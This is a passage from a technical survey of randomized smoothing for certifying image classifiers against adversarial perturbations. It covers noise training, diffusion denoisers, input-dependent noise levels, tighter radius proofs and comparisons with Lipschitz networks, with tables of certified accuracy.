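Both proposals still average over classes, which would hide the fact that a classifier with a certified accuracy of 23% certifies only 2% of its worst class. To show this, researchers would need to publish the figures for each class. If they also published the correct class's vote share on images where it is below one half, others could calculate the accuracy on single noisy copies instead of only bounding it.

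## What does a network learn when noise almost hides the input?

Mohapatra and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers did better than guessing even at σ = 3, so some class information survives very heavy noise. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) found that small networks trained on simple images with such heavy noise learn mainly the average image of each class.

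### Training on images that are mostly noise

Tahmassebpur and colleagues corrupt the training images and leave the labels correct. They use two kinds of corruption, each with a strength p between 0 (clean) and 1 (pure noise). With replacement noise, each pixel independently takes a random value with probability p and keeps its own value otherwise. With additive noise, every pixel is a weighted mix:

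noisy pixel = (1 − p) × clean pixel + p × random value.

Dividing the mix by 1 − p gives the clean image plus noise, as in randomized smoothing. If the image and the random values both have a standard deviation of 1, the noise level is p/(1 − p), so at p = 0.9 the noise has nine times the standard deviation of the image. On the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale, MNIST images have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the equivalent noise level is σ ≈ 2.7.

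The main experiment uses replacement noise, with random values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The images come from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). Each dataset has ten classes of 28-by-28 greyscale images. The networks have three hidden layers of 128 units and are fully connected, so their architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. They train on 54,210 corrupted images, with the noise drawn once per image, and then classify clean test images without a vote over noisy copies.

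With 75% of the training pixels replaced, the networks got 80–90% of the test images right on MNIST and 70–80% on the other two datasets. With 80% replaced, accuracy was still about 70% or higher on all three. It did not approach the 10% expected from guessing until p was near 1.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues say that training images at p = 0.75 are extremely hard for a person to recognise. They didn't test people, but Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, tested 20 observers on photographs in additive noise. The observers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. They were right half the time when the picture made up about 25% of the mix, or p ≈ 0.75. But naming one noisy picture is much harder than the network's task, which is to learn from over 5,000 noisy pictures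 of each class and then classify a clean one.

Replacement noise also hides less of the input than it seems to. The background of an MNIST digit is exactly 0, and the random draws almost never produce that value, so an exact zero almost certainly marks a surviving background pixel. Additive Gaussian noise leaves no such clue, and the networks behaved similarly under it when p was high.

### From a wide network to class averages

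The derivation starts from a known result about extremely wide networks trained on squared error. The parameters of such a network barely change during training, and its output for a new image is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights in this sum come from a kernel, a formula for how similar two images are. In a fully connected network, the kernel depends on the images only through their overlaps. The overlap of two images is the product of their values at each pixel, averaged over all pixels. Tahmassebpur and colleagues shift and scale each clean image to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the overlap of two clean images is their correlation.

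Now suppose that the training images are almost pure noise. The overlap between a clean test image and a noisy training image is

(1 − p) × overlap with the clean original + a random error of about 1/√d,

where d is the number of pixels. The overlap between two noisy training images contains (1 − p)², which is so small that a first-order expansion drops it. To this order, the training images are all equally unlike one another, so the kernel treats them alike. The classes then differ only in how much their members overlap with the test image.

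With N training images divided equally among C classes, adding up these overlaps gives the network's score for class i:

scoreᵢ ≈ constant + B (1 − p) (N/C) sᵢ + A √( N/(Cd) ) ξᵢ.

Here sᵢ is the overlap between the test image and the average clean image of class i, after subtracting the average of all images. The last term is the remaining noise, where ξᵢ is a standard Gaussian random variable. A and B depend on the network's depth, its activation function and the type of noise, but are the same for every class. Apart from the random term, the network predicts the class whose average training image is most similar to the input. The formula contains the clean average, although the network was trained only on noisy images, because the noise largely cancels when many images are added.

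The rule takes the same form for any depth because training examples are interchangeable at p = 1. When a faint trace of the images makes the examples distinguishable, its first effect on the scores can depend only on class averages.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues call this a nearest-class-mean rule, but it compares overlaps rather than distances. The two comparisons can give different classifications when some class averages have more contrast than others, because a high-contrast average tends to produce larger overlaps. Handwritten 1s, for example, look much alike, so their average has high contrast.

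### How many noisy images does it take?

Dividing the signal in the score by the size of the random term gives a ratio proportional to

(1 − p) √(Nd/C).

For p = 0.97 and 4,000 training images of 784 pixels in ten classes, the expression is 0.03 × √(4,000 × 784 / 10) = 16.8. Tahmassebpur and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as the square of this expression.

To see where this number comes from, suppose a test image has an overlap of 0.5 with the average of its class. A single noisy training image from that class contributes, on average, a signal of 0.015, with a random error of 0.036. Averaging over the 400 images in the class reduces the error to 0.0018, so the signal is about eight times as large as the error. At p = 0.99, the class would need nine times as many images to reach the same ratio.

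Tahmassebpur and colleagues tested the formula on MNIST at p = 0.97, with 1,000 to 4,000 training images enlarged to as many as 64 by 64 pixels. The squared ratio should be proportional to Nd, which would give a slope of 1 on logarithmic axes. They measured a slope of 1.03. Enlarging an image adds no detail, but each new pixel gets its own noise, so more of the noise averages out.

N counts images because each has only one noise pattern here. Fresh noise on every pass would raise the ratio.

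Learning class averages from noisy data takes few examples compared with learning the whole distribution of images. The number needed for the averages grows as 1/(1 − p)². For image generators, *How much is a noisy image worth?* (2024) proves, using mixtures of Gaussians, that replacing missing clean data takes exponentially more noisy examples. In its experiments, training on a few clean images and many noisy ones worked far better than training on either set alone.

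### How closely do trained networks follow the rule?

To test the formula directly, Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained networks with 2,048 units per layer on 4,000 images, using squared error and scaled inputs as the theory requires. At p = 0.97, they averaged the outputs of 5,000 networks, 50 for each of 100 noisy versions of the training set. With two fitted constants, the formula matched these averages almost exactly on all three datasets. With a third constant for the size of the random term, it also reproduced the fall in accuracy between p = 0.9 and p = 1.

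The outputs match so closely partly because averaging over 5,000 networks removes most of the random term. A single network's outputs follow the class averages, but with substantial error. The results were similar for additive Gaussian noise and for a deeper network, and accuracy varied little across four activation functions.

Below p ≈ 0.9, the networks were more accurate than the formula, and their advantage grew as the noise fell. They must therefore have used more than the class averages.

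The evidence is weaker for the smaller networks in the main experiment, which used raw pixel values and a different loss. Their accuracy equals that of a classifier based on clean class averages at about p = 0.9. Tahmassebpur and colleagues count this as agreement, but the networks' accuracy starts above that level and falls to 10%, so the two had to be equal at some value of p. The theory is also less certain for large training sets, because the expansion may not converge as N grows, though Tahmassebpur and colleagues argue that the neglected terms mostly rescale the same score.

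### Two classes with the same average

If two classes have the same average image, sᵢ is the same for both and the rule cannot distinguish them. For example, suppose an image consists of two values, each +1 (light) or −1 (dark). In one class the two values match, and in the other they differ. A clean image always reveals its class, but the average image is (0, 0) for both classes.

The pooled training data still contain the difference between the classes. Without noise, the product of the two values is +1 in one class and −1 in the other. With additive noise, its average is (1 − p)² in the first class and −(1 − p)² in the second. At p = 0.97, telling these averages apart at three standard errors takes about 4.9 million noisy images per class. If the classes differed in the average of a single value, +1 against −1, about 4,700 would be enough. Learning a difference that shows only in the product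 therefore takes about a thousand times as much data.

*Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues, 2021) studies the same arrangement with many uninformative coordinates added. In D dimensions, kernel methods need on the order of D² examples to do better than guessing. A network with four hidden units comes close to the best possible accuracy with on the order of D examples. Its first-layer weights can move towards the two informative directions during training, whereas a kernel's measure of similarity is fixed in advance.

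Tahmassebpur and colleagues treat the network as a kernel method, so their theory may exaggerate what ordinary networks miss. Their experiments can't show whether it does, because the class averages are informative in all three datasets. An experiment on classes with equal averages would be a much harder test of the theory.

Averages also take priority without the kernel approximation. In *Likelihood Maximization and Moment Matching in Low SNR Gaussian Mixture Models*, Katsevich and Bandeira (2020) analysed fitting clusters without labels when the noise is much larger than the distances between the clusters. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, first matches the overall average, then the variances and covariances, then finer statistics.

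As the earlier heavy-noise approximation implies, relying on the averages also adds few errors when classifying single noisy copies. In the two-value example at p = 0.75, or σ = 3, even the best rule is wrong on 47% of noisy copies. If the classes were "both light" and "both dark", the best rule would be wrong on 32%.

### Does the training noise have to match the test noise?

In another MNIST experiment, Tahmassebpur and colleagues also corrupted the test images, and this time they drew fresh training noise whenever the network received an image. For each level of test noise, the best level of training noise was close to the test level. This agrees with Cohen and colleagues' result for smoothing. For the case where the test noise is unknown, they averaged accuracy evenly over all test levels from 0 to 1, and training at p ≈ 0.65 gave the highest average.

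Each network did best on clean test images, whatever noise it was trained with. *Altitude Training* (Wager, Fithian and colleagues, 2014) had explained a similar effect in text classifiers trained on documents with randomly deleted words. As a document gets longer, the evidence about its class grows faster than the random variation. In their Gaussian approximation, a classifier that is wrong on 10% of half-length documents is wrong on only about 3.5% of complete ones. This works if the evidence is spread over many words. They also point out that deleting nearly all the words makes logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, behave much like naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence about the class.

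The type of noise can matter as much as its strength. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, then tested it on photographs with uniform noise (*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, 2018). It did no better than guessing, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people. But Jang and colleagues found that a network trained on Gaussian noise performed well on salt-and-pepper noise. Part of the difference may be that their network was first trained on clean photographs, while the earlier one was trained from scratch.

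### From small grey images to photographs

The class-average rule does not explain the accuracy of smoothed classifiers at the usual noise levels. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 correspond to p of about 0.56, 0.71 and 0.83. The MNIST networks outperformed the rule at such values of p.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues also caution that accuracy under heavy noise depends on the dataset. Digits are centred and similar in size, so their averages are recognisable, whereas dogs appear in so many poses and against so many backgrounds that their average is mostly a blur. The study includes no colour photographs, convolutional networks or transformers.

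Other studies trained convolutional networks with milder noise. When Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues replaced 20% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 training images, their 18-layer network still classified about 91% of clean test images correctly, and preliminary tests with 40% replaced showed the same pattern. Jang and colleagues used more noise to train a 19-layer network on 16 categories of photographs. Training on clean images combined with images at p = 0.8 worked well, but at p = 0.9 the network had trouble learning. Their random values varied less than those in the MNIST experiments, so these levels correspond to σ of only about 0.67 and 1.5. Training at a single noise level, without clean images, lowered accuracy on clean photographs.

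Tahmassebpur and colleagues did not calculate certified radii. This would be simple with two classes because the class-average rule then has a flat boundary. With exact vote shares, the radius would be the input's distance from that boundary.

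## Can accuracy be recovered, or the noise reduced?

Training on noisy images recovered most of the accuracy that a network trained on clean images lost when smoothed, but smoothed classifiers still did much worse than ordinary ones. Researchers have since tried to remove the noise before classification, to use less noise on inputs that need less, and to prove larger radii from the same votes. A denoiser cannot add class information to a noisy copy. The other two methods can preserve more of that information because they may allow a smaller σ.

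### Denoising before classifying

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, wanted to certify classifiers that they could not retrain, such as commercial image-recognition services. They put a denoiser D in front of the classifier f and smoothed the pair:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(D(x + ε)) = c ).

The certificate needs no change, because it holds for any base classifier, including f(D(·)). The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise of a known level, rather than find and remove the attacker's change, which earlier defences had tried to do without lasting success.

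Salman and colleagues trained denoisers in two ways. One minimises the squared error between the denoised and the clean image. The other, which they call the stability objective, trains the denoiser until the frozen classifier gives the denoised image the same class as the clean one. On CIFAR-10, the stability objective worked better when they had full access to the classifier. Their best certified accuracies with such access were:

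| Images | Radius | No denoiser | Denoiser | Noise-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 7% | 56% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 3% | 41% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0% | 19% | 21% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 4% | 33% | 52% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0% | 14% | 39% |

On CIFAR-10, the denoiser nearly made up for the lack of noise training. It helped much less on ImageNet, where training from scratch with the stability objective would have taken too much compute. The researchers considered the noise-trained classifier an upper limit for their method because that classifier's whole network could adapt to the noise.

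That limit did not last. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a published diffusion model as the denoiser and a published classifier, and trained nothing. A diffusion model learns to denoise images of the form

√α × clean image + √(1 − α) × standard Gaussian noise,

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows. Dividing by √α gives the clean image plus noise of variance (1 − α)/α. To denoise a smoothing copy, the program therefore finds the α for which (1 − α)/α = σ², multiplies the copy by √α and runs the denoiser once. (The models expect pixels from −1 to 1, so the program halves the resulting radius to return to the usual scale.) One diffusion model covers every σ, whereas the 2020 method needed a separate denoiser for each.

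The classifier in the ImageNet experiment had 305 million parameters and got 88.6% of clean images right. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet with that of other methods:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (2019) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Custom denoiser (2020) | 33% | 14% | 6% | – |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
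| Diffusion denoiser, smaller classifier (2025 rerun) | 61.0% | 41.4% | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| One network for both steps (2025) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

Each entry uses the best of a few noise levels for that radius. The test sets held only 500 or 1,000 images, so gaps of two or three points mean little.

The last two rows come from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), in which Lei, Berner and colleagues reran the diffusion method with a smaller classifier. That classifier is right on 81.35% of clean images, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 10 points below the published figure. Much of the 2022 gain therefore seems to come from a better classifier rather than the denoiser.

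Lei and colleagues' own method has no separate denoiser. It first trains a network to give similar internal representations to two versions of an image at neighbouring noise levels, and different ones to different images. The network then learns the class labels from noisy images. The method's medium-sized version, which matches the smaller classifier in size, certified 62.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 45.2% at radius 1.0, against 61.0% and 41.4% for the denoiser and classifier together. Certifying one image with 10,000 noisy copies took 6 seconds instead of almost 4 minutes. So a single network can learn what the denoiser supplies, but apparently not through the usual training method. When Lei and colleagues skipped the first stage, their transformer was hard to train on noisy images.

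### Why a denoiser helps if it adds no information

Denoising cannot add information about the class, by the data processing inequality, but the denoiser has already learned what images generally look like from clean images, without needing labels. A noise-trained classifier has to learn this and the classes together from labelled examples. Denoised images also resemble the ones an existing classifier was trained on, which makes it possible to use a classifier that has had far more training.

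The better results raise the lower bound on how much information about the label survives the noise. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues classified 88.1% of images correctly and certified 76.7% at radius 0.25, 63.0% at 0.5 and 45.3% at 0.75. These radii require vote shares of at least 84.1%, 97.7% and 99.9%. If the correct label won a majority of votes on every correctly classified image, adding up the guaranteed shares shows that their base classifier is right on at least 80% of single noisy copies. The same calculation gives 66% for the network of Cohen and colleagues. By Fano's inequality, the 80% figure means that a noisy copy carries at least 1.9 of the label's 3.32 bits, well above the earlier bound of 1.13 bits. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, where individual pixels are barely readable, Carlini and colleagues' method is right on at least 65% of single copies, so at least 5.5 of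 the label's 9.97 bits survive.

An image generator normally removes noise in many small steps, adding a little new noise at each one. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate when images were denoised in one step instead. They suggest that the first step already has all the available information about the image, and that further steps can only destroy some of it.

Suppose a noisy copy leaves a 60% chance of a cat and a 40% chance of a dog. Always guessing "cat" is best, and is right 60% of the time. A many-step denoiser draws one sharp picture, which shows a cat in 60% of runs and a dog in 40%, so classifying that picture is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Drawing several pictures and taking a vote makes the better guess more likely but takes longer. In the rerun by Lei and colleagues, a many-step method called DensePure certified 57.0% of ImageNet images at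 radius 0.5 with one picture per copy and 64.6% with five, compared with 61.0% for the one-step method. With five pictures, certifying an image took 52 minutes.

One-step denoising also performs poorly under heavy noise. At radius 3 on ImageNet, the diffusion method certifies 13.1% of images, about the same as the 12% from noise training in 2019 and well below the 20% from the adversarial training that Salman, Yang and colleagues introduced that year. This is probably because the denoiser's output approximates an average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy copy. Under heavy noise this average is blurry, so the classifier again receives images unlike those it was trained on. If so, training the classifier further on denoised images should help. On CIFAR-10, doing this raised certified accuracy from 76.7% to 79.3% at radius 0.25 and from 32.1% to 35.5% at radius 1.0.

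### Choosing the noise for each input

Small details vanish under lighter noise than large shapes do, which seems a good reason to pick σ separately for each input. However, the obvious way of doing this invalidates the certificate.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) points out that the proof of the certified radius requires the same noise distribution for the clean and the attacked input, and that several published methods with input-dependent noise may violate this. For example, suppose class A fills a strip of width 2 and class B fills everything else. At the middle of the strip, with σ = 0.25, class A gets 99.99% of the vote and the formula gives a radius of 0.96. Now suppose the noise switches to σ = 2 for any input more than 0.1 to the right of the middle. If an attacker moves the input 0.2 to the right, class A's share drops to 38% and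 the answer flips, even though the input has moved only about a fifth of the supposed radius.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* repairs the argument by requiring the noise level to stay constant near the input. If σ is the same everywhere within a distance R_σ, the system behaves inside that ball like an ordinary smoothed classifier with one σ, and the usual certificate R_c applies there. The valid radius is

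min( R_σ, R_c ).

In the strip example this is 0.1. For real images, the method obtains R_σ by using smoothing a second time. A separate network classifies noisy copies of the input, and a vote over its outputs selects one of the levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The certificate for that vote gives R_σ, the radius within which the selected level cannot change. The failure probabilities of the two certificates add up, so each is allowed half of the usual 0.1%. Earlier methods kept σ constant by storing a region around each test input, so their answers depended on earlier inputs.

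The paper tested this on CIFAR-10 with a diffusion denoiser and 10,000 noisy copies:

| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 1.25 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for all inputs | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 for all inputs | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| 1.00 for all inputs | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Chosen per input | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 12.7% | 3.5% |
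| Chosen per input, classifier retrained | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

The paper emphasises relative gains of 15.6% to 20.0%, at radii from 0.5 to 1.0, over another method that adapts the noise to the input. A fixed σ of 0.50 does better than either per-input version at every radius in the table up to 1.25, even though its classifier was not retrained. Its certified accuracy falls to zero at radius 2.0 because 10,000 votes cannot certify a radius above 1.60 at that noise level. On ImageNet, the retrained per-input system also certifies less than a fixed σ. At radius 1.0 it certifies 48.0%, compared with 52.4% for a σ of 0.50, and at radius 2.0 it certifies 17.0%, compared with 24.0% for a σ of 1.00.

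The advantage is therefore that a single per-input system gives some guarantee at both small and large radii, while any fixed σ fails at one or the other. The per-input system takes about 60% longer, 22.6 seconds per input instead of 14.1.

Lighter noise preserves more class information in each copy of the inputs that receive it. But the network that picks the noise has to work under noise of at least 1.0, the largest level available, so that its own certificate does not limit the final radius. It therefore has to identify inputs that need light noise using only heavily noised copies of them. This difficulty and the rule that the smaller of the two radii counts probably explain part of the disappointing accuracy.

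### Proving a larger radius from the same noise

The usual certificate assumes the worst base classifier that fits the observed vote shares. Knowing more about the actual base classifier rules out some of the worst cases, which can increase the certified radius. This leaves the smoothed classifier, and therefore its clean accuracy, unchanged. Someone who needs only the original radius could reach it with less noise.

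Double sampling gives more information by testing the base classifier with a second noise distribution. In the earlier example, the vote share was 90% at σ = 0.5. The worst case is a flat boundary at distance 0.64, for which the share would fall to 74% at σ = 1. If the user measures 90% again at σ = 1, the boundary cannot be flat. The smoothed classifier at σ = 0.5 must then be robust beyond 0.64, although calculating how far takes a harder optimisation.

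Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, developed the theory for any number of extra noises. Each added noise shrinks the set of classifiers that fit the measurements, so the certificate can only improve. They prove that for noise spread evenly over a cube, enough extra noises bring the certificate as close as desired to the smoothed classifier's true robustness. For a cone-shaped region and noise spread evenly over a ball, they show that the usual certificate can become almost useless in high dimensions even when the true vote share barely changes under attack.

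Ettedgui and colleagues tested whether the usual certificate could be improved for three CIFAR-10 networks trained on uniform noise in a ball. If the certificate were the best possible, the winning class's share of the votes would have to fall as the ball grew. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the share rose when they increased the ball's radius by 0.05. The test doesn't show how much larger the certified radii could be. They didn't compute improved certificates for real networks, because their general proof needs a number of noise distributions that grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and finding the worst remaining classifier is a difficult optimisation even with a few distributions.

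A bound on how fast the base classifier's output can change, called a Lipschitz constant, can also increase the certified radius. The worst case in the usual proof is a classifier that jumps from one class to the other at the boundary, but a network whose class probability changes by at most L per unit of distance needs a distance of at least 1/L to go from 0 to 1. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, used this limit to derive a larger radius for smoothing that averages class probabilities instead of counting votes. For L = 4 and a probability near one half, their formula makes the radius about 18% larger at σ = 0.12, where 1/L is about twice σ. At σ = 0.5 the gain is only about 1%, so the method helps least at high noise levels, where smoothing loses the most accuracy.

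A valid L is also hard to get. Multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a safe value, but for a 110-layer network trained at σ = 0.5 the product is about 10 billion. A search near test images found a rate of about 19, but it may have missed steeper places. Delattre and colleagues therefore present the accuracies based on it as an explanation of why smoothed classifiers resist attacks better than their certificates guarantee, not as guarantees themselves. Their measurements support Bishop's result that noise in training flattens a network, since the estimated rate fell from 235 without noise to 19 at σ = 0.5 and 3.8 at σ = 1.

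The same paper also recovers some radius by changing how it is computed from the votes. The standard procedure abstains when the winner has less than half of the votes, even if the runner-up is far behind. Suppose the winner has 45% at σ = 0.5 and the runner-up 20%. If these shares were exact, the full formula, which uses both, would give a radius of 0.18. In practice the shares are estimated, and computing a separate confidence bound for each of 1,000 classes would make every bound looser. Delattre and colleagues therefore use the first 100 votes to merge the unlikely classes, which usually leaves three to five groups to bound. This needs no additional runs of the network and helps with inputs whose votes are scattered, which are common under heavy noise.

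*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that if a system discards noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure, putting the remaining vote shares into the usual formula can certify too large a radius. In the paper's example, σ is 1, the input is the number −0.1, and the system keeps only copies below −1, which vote for class 0, or above 1, which vote for class 1. Class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The formula doesn't account for the change in how many copies are kept as the input moves.

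Dividing by all the copies, including the discarded ones, fixes the problem. Class 0 then has a share of 18.4% and class 1 has 13.6%, and the full formula gives exactly 0.1. A denoiser doesn't cause this problem because it processes every copy by the same fixed rule after the noise is added, so every copy is counted.

### Changes bounded per pixel

All the radii so far limit the Euclidean length of the attacker's change. In many studies of adversarial examples, the attacker can instead change every pixel value by up to some ε, often 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. Such a change can be as long as ε√d, which is 1.7 for a 32-by-32 colour image and 12.2 for a 224-by-224 one. With a vote share of 97.7%, certifying that radius requires σ = 0.87 for the small image and σ = 6.1 for the large one.

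Replacing Gaussian noise with another kind does not avoid the growth with √d for such attacks. Let s be the typical standard deviation of the noise per pixel value. Multiply each noise value by +1 or −1 according to some fixed pattern, and add the results. Averaged over all patterns, the variance of this sum is ds², so at least one pattern gives a standard deviation of s√d or less. An attacker who adds ε times that pattern to the image shifts the sum by εd. If s is much smaller than ε√d, this shift is much larger than the sum's standard deviation, and a base classifier that looks only at the sum can give nearly all its votes to one class before the attack and to another after it. A certificate that has to hold for every base classifier can therefore cover the attack only if s is at least of the order of ε√d.

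Ettedgui and colleagues review the published versions of this result. Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that noise strong enough to certify high-dimensional images against per-pixel changes leads to a trivial classifier. Kumar and colleagues considered distances that take the p-th root of the summed p-th powers of the changes, for which p = 2 is the Euclidean distance and very large p approaches the largest single change. For certain families of noise, they showed that the largest certifiable radius shrinks as

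1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

Yang and colleagues extended this result to more kinds of noise. The certified radius need not shrink as the input dimension d grows if changes are measured by Euclidean distance, but it shrinks as 1/√d if the limit is on the change to each pixel.

How serious this is depends on what the extra pixels contain. If the larger image is an enlargement of the smaller one, averaging 7-by-7 blocks reduces σ = 6.1 to 0.87, the level that the small image needed. In that case, the tolerable noise per pixel grows with √d, just as the required noise does. Even so, smoothed classifiers get only about half of CIFAR-10 right near σ = 0.87. Averaging doesn't help with details that exist only at full resolution, so a task that depends on them would suffer the full effect of the larger noise.

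Ettedgui and colleagues reply that the barrier comes from current certificates, not from smoothing itself. The argument above relies on an extreme base classifier that looks at one particular sum, and facts about the actual classifier could rule out that case. This is true in principle, but using those facts requires the hard computation they describe. Masking irrelevant pixels, as Lyu and colleagues do, is more practical because the attacker can then influence the output through fewer values.

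### Networks that certify without noise

If noise is the main reason for lost accuracy, a method that certifies the same radius without noise should be more accurate. Lipschitz networks allow this comparison because their layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so the class scores change no faster than the input does. The certified radius is the winning score's lead divided by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink. Computing it takes one run of the network, with no chance of failure from sampling.

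Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built the largest networks of this kind so far, with up to two billion parameters. Each layer combines matrices that rotate or reflect the data, sideways shifts of part of the image, and absolute values, all of which respect the distance limit. The table sets their best results beside those of smoothing:

| Images | Radius | Lipschitz network | Smoothing |
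|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no extra data | 0.42 | 45.9% | at least 58.1% |
| CIFAR-10, extra data | 0.42 | 55.8% | at least 63.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 41.2% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet, noise training (2019) | 1.0 | 22.4% | 37% |
| ImageNet, diffusion denoiser (2022) | 1.0 | 22.4% | 54.3% |

The smoothing figures for CIFAR-10 are certified accuracies at radius 0.5, so the accuracies at 0.42 are at least as high. The first figure, which Carlini and colleagues list for comparison, comes from noise training with a penalty for inconsistent answers across noisy copies, and the second comes from their own diffusion method. The "extra data" was a set of additional generated images for the Lipschitz network, and a much larger photo collection, used for pretraining, for the smoothed classifier. The 56.1% figure for ImageNet comes from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh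 and Bojchevski, 2026), which used σ = 0.5 and 2,000 noisy copies per image.

Smoothing has the higher certified accuracy in every row. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, even the smoothed 50-layer network from 2019 scores 15 points higher than the two-billion-parameter network trained without noise. Switching to today's noise-free networks would therefore not recover the accuracy that smoothing loses at these radii. Cohen and colleagues gave a likely reason in 2019 when they noted that smoothing does not restrict what the base classifier can express. The noise-free networks are restricted by a Lipschitz limit on every layer.

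The comparison can't measure how much accuracy is lost to robustness itself, since each method also loses accuracy for reasons of its own. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for the two radii, without noise. Clean accuracy was 57.0% for the network trained for radius 0.14 and 41.0% for the one trained for radius 1.0. The 16-point difference must come from the robustness requirement or from the difficulty of training under the Lipschitz limit. The training difficulty clearly matters, because making the network four times as wide on a 400-class part of ImageNet raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%, and the gains showed no sign of stopping.

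Hu and colleagues also object to smoothing on practical grounds. They argue that a failure rate of 0.1% may be too high where security is critical, and that most tests have used 1,000 images or fewer because the classifier must run thousands of times per image.

At small radii on CIFAR-10, the noise-free network may already be as good as the diffusion method. With extra data, it reaches a clean accuracy of 92.7% and certifies 81.7% at radius 0.14. The diffusion method has a clean accuracy of 88.1% at σ = 0.25, or 91.2% with a retrained classifier, and linear interpolation between its results at radii 0 and 0.25 gives about 82% at 0.14. But σ = 0.25 is more noise than such a small radius requires. A fairer comparison would use a diffusion denoiser at σ = 0.12, but Carlini and colleagues tested nothing below 0.25.
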